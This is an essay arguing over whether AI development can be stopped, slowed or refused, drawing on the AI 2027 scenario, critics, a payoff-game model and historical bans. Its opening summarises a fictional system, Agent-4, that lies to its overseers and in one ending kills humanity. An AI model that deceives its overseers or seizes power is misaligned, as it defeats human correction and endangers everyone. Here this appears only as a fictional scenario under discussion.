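In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival to build AI that can do AI research. By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have reason to distrust the latest system, Agent-4, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The reader then chooses between two endings. In the first, the committee votes six to four to continue, and AI eventually kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the second, OpenBrain slows down, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and develops a safer system.

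*AI 2027* has two endings. Bender announced on the podcast that "we're gonna pick the bad ending", and she and Hanna gave the other one only a few minutes. That is a serious omission in an episode about the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable, because in this story everyone would have survived if two people had voted differently. *AI 2027* also says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. Its stated aim was to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures".

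Hanna's complaint about the politics of the scenario is stronger. She studies protest, and she noticed that the public's main contribution is a 10,000-person march in Washington, which is small for that city. She put the protests against the Iraq War at 300,000. She thought the scenario treated ordinary people like background characters in a video game, and a listener pointed out that the word "union" never appears. *AI 2027* doesn't treat catastrophe as inevitable, but in both of its endings OpenBrain goes on to build AI far beyond human ability. Nobody in the story gets to refuse the technology, and a committee of ten makes the one decision that counts.

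In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, went further and published *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan involves an international deal and a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely". Bender could fairly say that this plan still leads to superintelligence, only later. But the document also includes a longer halt, called Plan S. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a co-author told a reader who wanted something stricter that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

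### A study that finds determinism on every side

In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for something close to what Bender describes. They chose one text for each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. A statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna works, represented critical scholars. They compared the future each text imagines, its view of society and its values, the role it gives to science and technology, and whether it presents AI's course as fixed or open to human choice.

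Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the writing of Andreessen, DAIR and MIRI. Andreessen trusts free markets and technology to bring prosperity and dismisses every other route. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist, and the researchers add that some critical scholars regard reform as futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic".

This finding supports Bender only if determinism is defined very broadly. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI fatalistic because it expects disaster unless governments take drastic action, but they also report that MIRI wants those governments to create a global "off switch" for AI. By this standard, a doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without treatment is a fatalist. MIRI is not a technological determinist in the usual sense, because it thinks governments can stop AI. DAIR isn't one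 either, and the paper credits it with treating a decision not to build something as a principled choice. If Bender uses the finding against MIRI, she also has to accept it against DAIR, her co-author's institute.

Three texts can show that people who agree on little else give a similar warning, that the future is fixed unless everyone adopts their remedy soon, but not how common such warnings are in each camp. Andreessen in particular may speak for few people besides himself. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a "snapshot" and say they did not trace how such ideas reach officials. They cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach that used more official material, the AI policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable while planning to get more of it.

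## Can AI in fact be refused?

The critics have to answer two serious objections. The first is that AI works, so it can't be a con. The second is that developers compete with one another, so nobody can stop.

### The reply that AI works

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, says that reading Bender and Hanna's book is "like time-travelling back to 2020". The reviewer thinks the book describes the AI of that year fairly well but ignores later advances, such as new mathematical proofs, software written by AI, and well-researched answers with sources in seconds. Bender and Hanna call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete". The reviewer answers that they consider only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out the later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. The reviewer also complains that the book lists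 harms without comparing them with benefits. For example, it discusses bad advice from AI therapists but not the possibility of good advice.

Bender and Hanna finished the book in late 2024, and the technology has since moved much further from their picture of it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns which calculations are too long for any computer to do efficiently. Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, called its proof "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

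More ordinary work has changed too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents were much worse at some jobs than others, but these results are evidence that the technology is not mostly useless.

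So the claim that AI is mostly hype is wrong. Bender's more careful claim is easier to defend. In January 2026, Bender wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, "but in fact it does not". This is a claim about a word, so no theorem can refute it, but it has become harder to defend because the same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and answer customers' letters.

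A publisher can replace a good writer with a bad program if the program is cheap enough and readers don't leave. Bender and Hanna can therefore consistently predict both lost jobs and worse work. The reviewer's objection that AI can't both replace writers and be useless is wrong.

None of this shows that anyone has to adopt AI, and the AI Now Institute's case is meant to hold even if the products work. The reviewer relies on the same distinction to defend research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Bender and Hanna reject this research because they think it presupposes "that AI development is inevitable". The reviewer replies that people can sensibly plan for bioweapons without thinking them inevitable, and that whether AI is inevitable and whether it is desirable are separate questions. The reviewer is right on both points, and by the same reasoning,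 a list of AI's achievements can't establish that its spread is inevitable.

The achievements do make refusing AI riskier, since a country that rejects AI that does research may fall behind one that accepts it.

### The reply that nobody can stop

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written*, by its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water gets to the bottom.

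They first argue that inventions arrive when the necessary earlier inventions exist. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

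They then argue that societies can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. They expect AI to be like nuclear weapons, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and a nation that declined it would "quickly fall far behind". They conclude that full automation is desirable and that people should hurry it along, and the essay closes with a job advertisement for software engineers. The essay is a rare case of someone asserting, in turn, all three of the messages that Dean accused people of conflating.

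In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago challenges the historical case for inevitability. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. If a defender of inevitability replies that Mexico got carts eventually, Drago says, the theory has become impossible to disprove. He also thinks people chose the timing of the AI boom. Google chose to publish the research behind today's language models, donors chose to fund OpenAI when it was a charity, and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, wants people to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, so he is arguing for reform rather than refusal.

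He is less convincing about the job advertisement. Like Sacasas, he finds it odd that people who are sure of an outcome would work to bring it about, but the founders of Mechanize openly say they want automation sooner.

The essay has a larger gap. Simultaneous invention shows that Hall could not have prevented cheap aluminium on his own, but not what would have happened if Hall, Héroult and their governments had all agreed not to pursue it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes this objection in a short reply. He accepts that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent" but says the essay rules out the possibility of it becoming one. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This is a big concession because many people who call for a halt are asking for a delay.

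Alice Cecile, a programmer and ecologist who dislikes AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026). She calls AI "an unfolding disaster" and blames it for surveillance, carbon emissions, lost livelihoods and the unpaid use of artists' work. Yet she tells people who hate AI that they can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can "barely" regulate it in any way that matters. She knows this resembles the boosters' claim that people must get on board or be left behind, and says she used to distrust it too.

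Cecile accepts the irreversibility claim and most of the development claim, but she rejects the adoption claim. "We must adapt, even if we do not need to *adopt*," she writes. Her position is a counterexample to the idea that only people with something to sell find AI unstoppable. Her remark about boycotts is plausible, because investors have been paying for much of AI's growth and a customer boycott would affect them slowly. She dismisses regulation too quickly, since it has stopped people from doing profitable things before.

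### A game with two developers

Whether competition makes stopping impossible depends on what the competitors want, as a small invented game illustrates. Two developers each decide whether to stop or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| This developer | The other stops | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 4 | 1 |
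| Continues | 3 | 2 |

The best result is for both to stop. The worst is to stop alone and watch the other pull ahead. Let *p* be the probability, in this developer's opinion, that the other will stop. Then the average payoffs are:

- Stop: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- Continue: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Stopping has the higher expected value when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above one half. A developer who puts *p* at 60 per cent should stop, since stopping gives 2.8 and continuing gives 2.6. If a year of speeches about how nobody can stop AI lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, continuing gives 2.4 and stopping gives 2.2. If both developers heard the speeches, both continue, so the prediction comes true only because they believed it, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had stopped.

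This quantifies the race pressure that Fisher and Severini described. They think admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments and companies more room to decide.

Trust gets harder with more players. If a developer gets the payoff of 4 only when five rivals all stop, and the rivals decide independently, each rival has to be about 87 per cent likely to stop for stopping to be the developer's better bet.

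Suppose the 4 and the 3 are swapped, so that the best result is to continue while the other developer stops. Stopping then gives 1 + 2*p* and continuing gives 2 + 2*p*. Continuing always gives exactly 1 more, so even a developer who is certain that its rival will stop has just as much reason to continue. Changing how people talk about AI doesn't alter this, and only enforcement helps. A penalty larger than 1 for continuing would make stopping the better choice, but if inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be larger than 4. Both developers would gain from such a rule, because each would get 3 instead of 2. A company that says it would like to stop but can't do it alone should therefore be asking for a law that also binds its rivals.

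The critics' argument is strongest in the first game, where belief decides the outcome. Barnett and colleagues describe something closer to the second, because they think the advantage of having AI is overwhelming. Neither game fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. On that view, continuing alone is also a disaster, and a developer who came to accept this would lose nothing by stopping. Much of the disagreement over whether AI can be stopped is therefore about what the winner would get.

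### Stopping development

Human cloning is the standard example of a technology that people held back. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned cloning babies, and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle to cloning humans is unlikely to be purely technical.

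Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but they think we can learn little from it, because cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are right that AI is different. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait for the child to grow up, while a company that trains a better model can sell it the same month. Cloning shows that countries can leave a technology alone when hardly anyone would gain by pursuing it.

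Blinding lasers are a better test, because armies did want them. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for sale. Armies have largely complied, but the protocol banned only one cruel use of lasers, so they gave up very little. They had many other ways to disable a soldier, and they could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. A ban on using AI to choose human targets would be comparable, but a ban on more capable AI would require giving up much more.

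Mechanize's founders prefer to compare AI to nuclear weapons, but the comparison supports them less than they suppose. Nine states have the bomb, and others that could have built it, such as Germany and Japan, did not. Treaties, inspections and the protection of a nuclear-armed ally all helped limit the spread. The record is fairly good for limiting who has a technology but poor for abolishing one, since South Africa is the only country to have dismantled bombs it built itself.

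People can also obstruct the data centres that AI runs on. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of data-centre projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though most of that was only delayed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data-centre project, but the developer went on to pursue it on the same land under county rules. The opposition has since become a concern for investors. When technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried, among other things, about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

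Residents who oppose data centers usually object to the water use, the noise or their electricity bills rather than to AI itself, and many of them presumably use chatbots. But a company can't train a large model without data centers, and if enough towns refuse them, new models will come later and cost more. This counts against the idea that nobody can affect the pace of AI, although a developer can still build in another country.

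A national law would reach further. In November 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. "No industry gets to police itself," one of them said (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

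The draft would also let a federal AI centre make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into building their models. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI, and think it would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. In the game, this power is the penalty for continuing. An American company would no longer need to fear that an American rival would pull ahead, but the bill would not bind Chinese companies.

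The SAFE AI Act is a long way from being law. It has one Republican backer, and although its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors also do not want to refuse AI. One of them, Don Beyer, hopes for "an age of responsible AI innovation". But a legislature that can limit AI can limit it strictly, and a draft like this is hard to reconcile with the claim that lawmakers can only watch.

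### Withdrawing a technology already in use

Supersonic passenger flight bears on the irreversibility claim. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise, and Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, carried its last passengers in 2003 after 27 years of service. Passenger service ended even though engineers still knew how to build supersonic aircraft and air forces kept flying them.

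Concorde was expensive to run and airlines had slower aircraft that did the job, which explains much of what people sometimes credit to public refusal. Only 14 Concordes were in airline service, and they couldn't be copied like software. The comparison therefore applies to an AI model that a company runs on its own servers, but not to one that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawal isn't necessarily permanent, either. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

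### Declining to adopt

The best evidence against the adoption claim comes from the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. The guild went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main issues. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI. It has to tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it can't treat AI output as a writer's work to reduce someone's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

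So each writer won the right to refuse AI, but AI itself stayed in the industry. The writers could win this because studios had almost no other source of scripts. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and few can stop an industry for five months. The first reply to the critics matters again here, because if AI learns to write scripts that audiences like, the next strike will cost the studios less and the writers will have less bargaining power.

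Other people refuse AI privately and only in part. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults in the United Kingdom, conducted in June 2026, in which 42 per cent said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance, which 29 per cent chose, while 22 per cent preferred to keep working as they already did. Neither reason depends on AI performing badly, which is awkward for critics who mostly try to show that it does.

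The share of people who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 to 52 per cent between October 2023 and June 2026, a small change for a period in which AI improved so much. Generation Z adults were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use, so limiting use doesn't mean abstaining. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI: the growing UK pushback*, add that a lack of skills doesn't fully explain why people reject AI.

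It is hard to say how much of this is a wish to stop. Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* describes a separate King's study in which two-thirds of people favoured close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development. Elena Simperl, who directs the college's AI institute, concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" and wants it done better. She may be right about what people would like best, but the two-thirds who favoured close regulation were also willing to accept a slower pace.

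The 42 per cent who limit their use show that people can turn down a good deal of AI on their own. But Devlin reported that most people in the same survey thought they would struggle to avoid it entirely. People can choose not to use a chatbot, but they can't decide alone whether a bank uses AI to assess loans or an employer uses it to sort applications. Devlin wants people to be able to choose when AI is used on them and to opt out where it matters. For a loan applicant to opt out, the bank would have to keep a person who can make the decision.
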